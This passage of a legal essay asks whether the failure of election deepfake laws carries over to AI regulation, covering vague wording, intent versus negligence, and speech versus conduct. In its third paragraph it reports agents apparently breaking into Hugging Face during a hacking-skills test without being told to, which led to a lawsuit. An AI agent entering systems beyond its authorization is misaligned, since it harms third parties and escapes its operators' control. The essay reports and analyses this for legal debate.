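The wording of the laws supports this inference. A judge found the phrase "electoral prospects" in California's election law too vague, and "significant harm" and "social needs" are hardly clearer. It is also harder to decide what state of mind a law on chatbots should require. Someone who posts a deepfake has normally seen it, whereas a chatbot's developer can't know what it will say to each user. A law that requires intent will therefore excuse nearly every developer, while a law that ignores state of mind will punish even careful ones.

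But the election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana failed mainly because they restricted political speech, and no definition of a deepfake, however exact, would have changed that. The inference depends on the assumption that deepfake laws fail because the harm is hard to define. Hacking a hospital or growing a dangerous virus is not speech, so the law can forbid either one regardless of any message it conveys, much as federal rules forbade a false caller ID whatever the fake Biden said. Legislators can also regulate the materials, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers.

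Tone makes a similar distinction between what an AI system says and what it does. His example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the break-in was expression.

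The difficulties over state of mind and enforcement also apply to AI agents, even where the First Amendment isn't an obstacle. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. A negligence claim would fit better. But if an unknown person had run the agents at home on a downloaded model, the authorities might have had nobody to sue.

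The lesson from deepfakes applies most to manipulation and companion chatbots, where the alleged harm comes from words, and least to hacking and weapons work. Technical help falls in between, because working malware written by a model is text that also does something when a computer runs it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which Lyons discusses, an appeals court held that code for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the code did. A state could probably defend a ban on supplying malware in the same way. An explanation of how the malware works is closer to the mushroom encyclopedia, but a user can get both the malware and the explanation from the same chatbot in one conversation.
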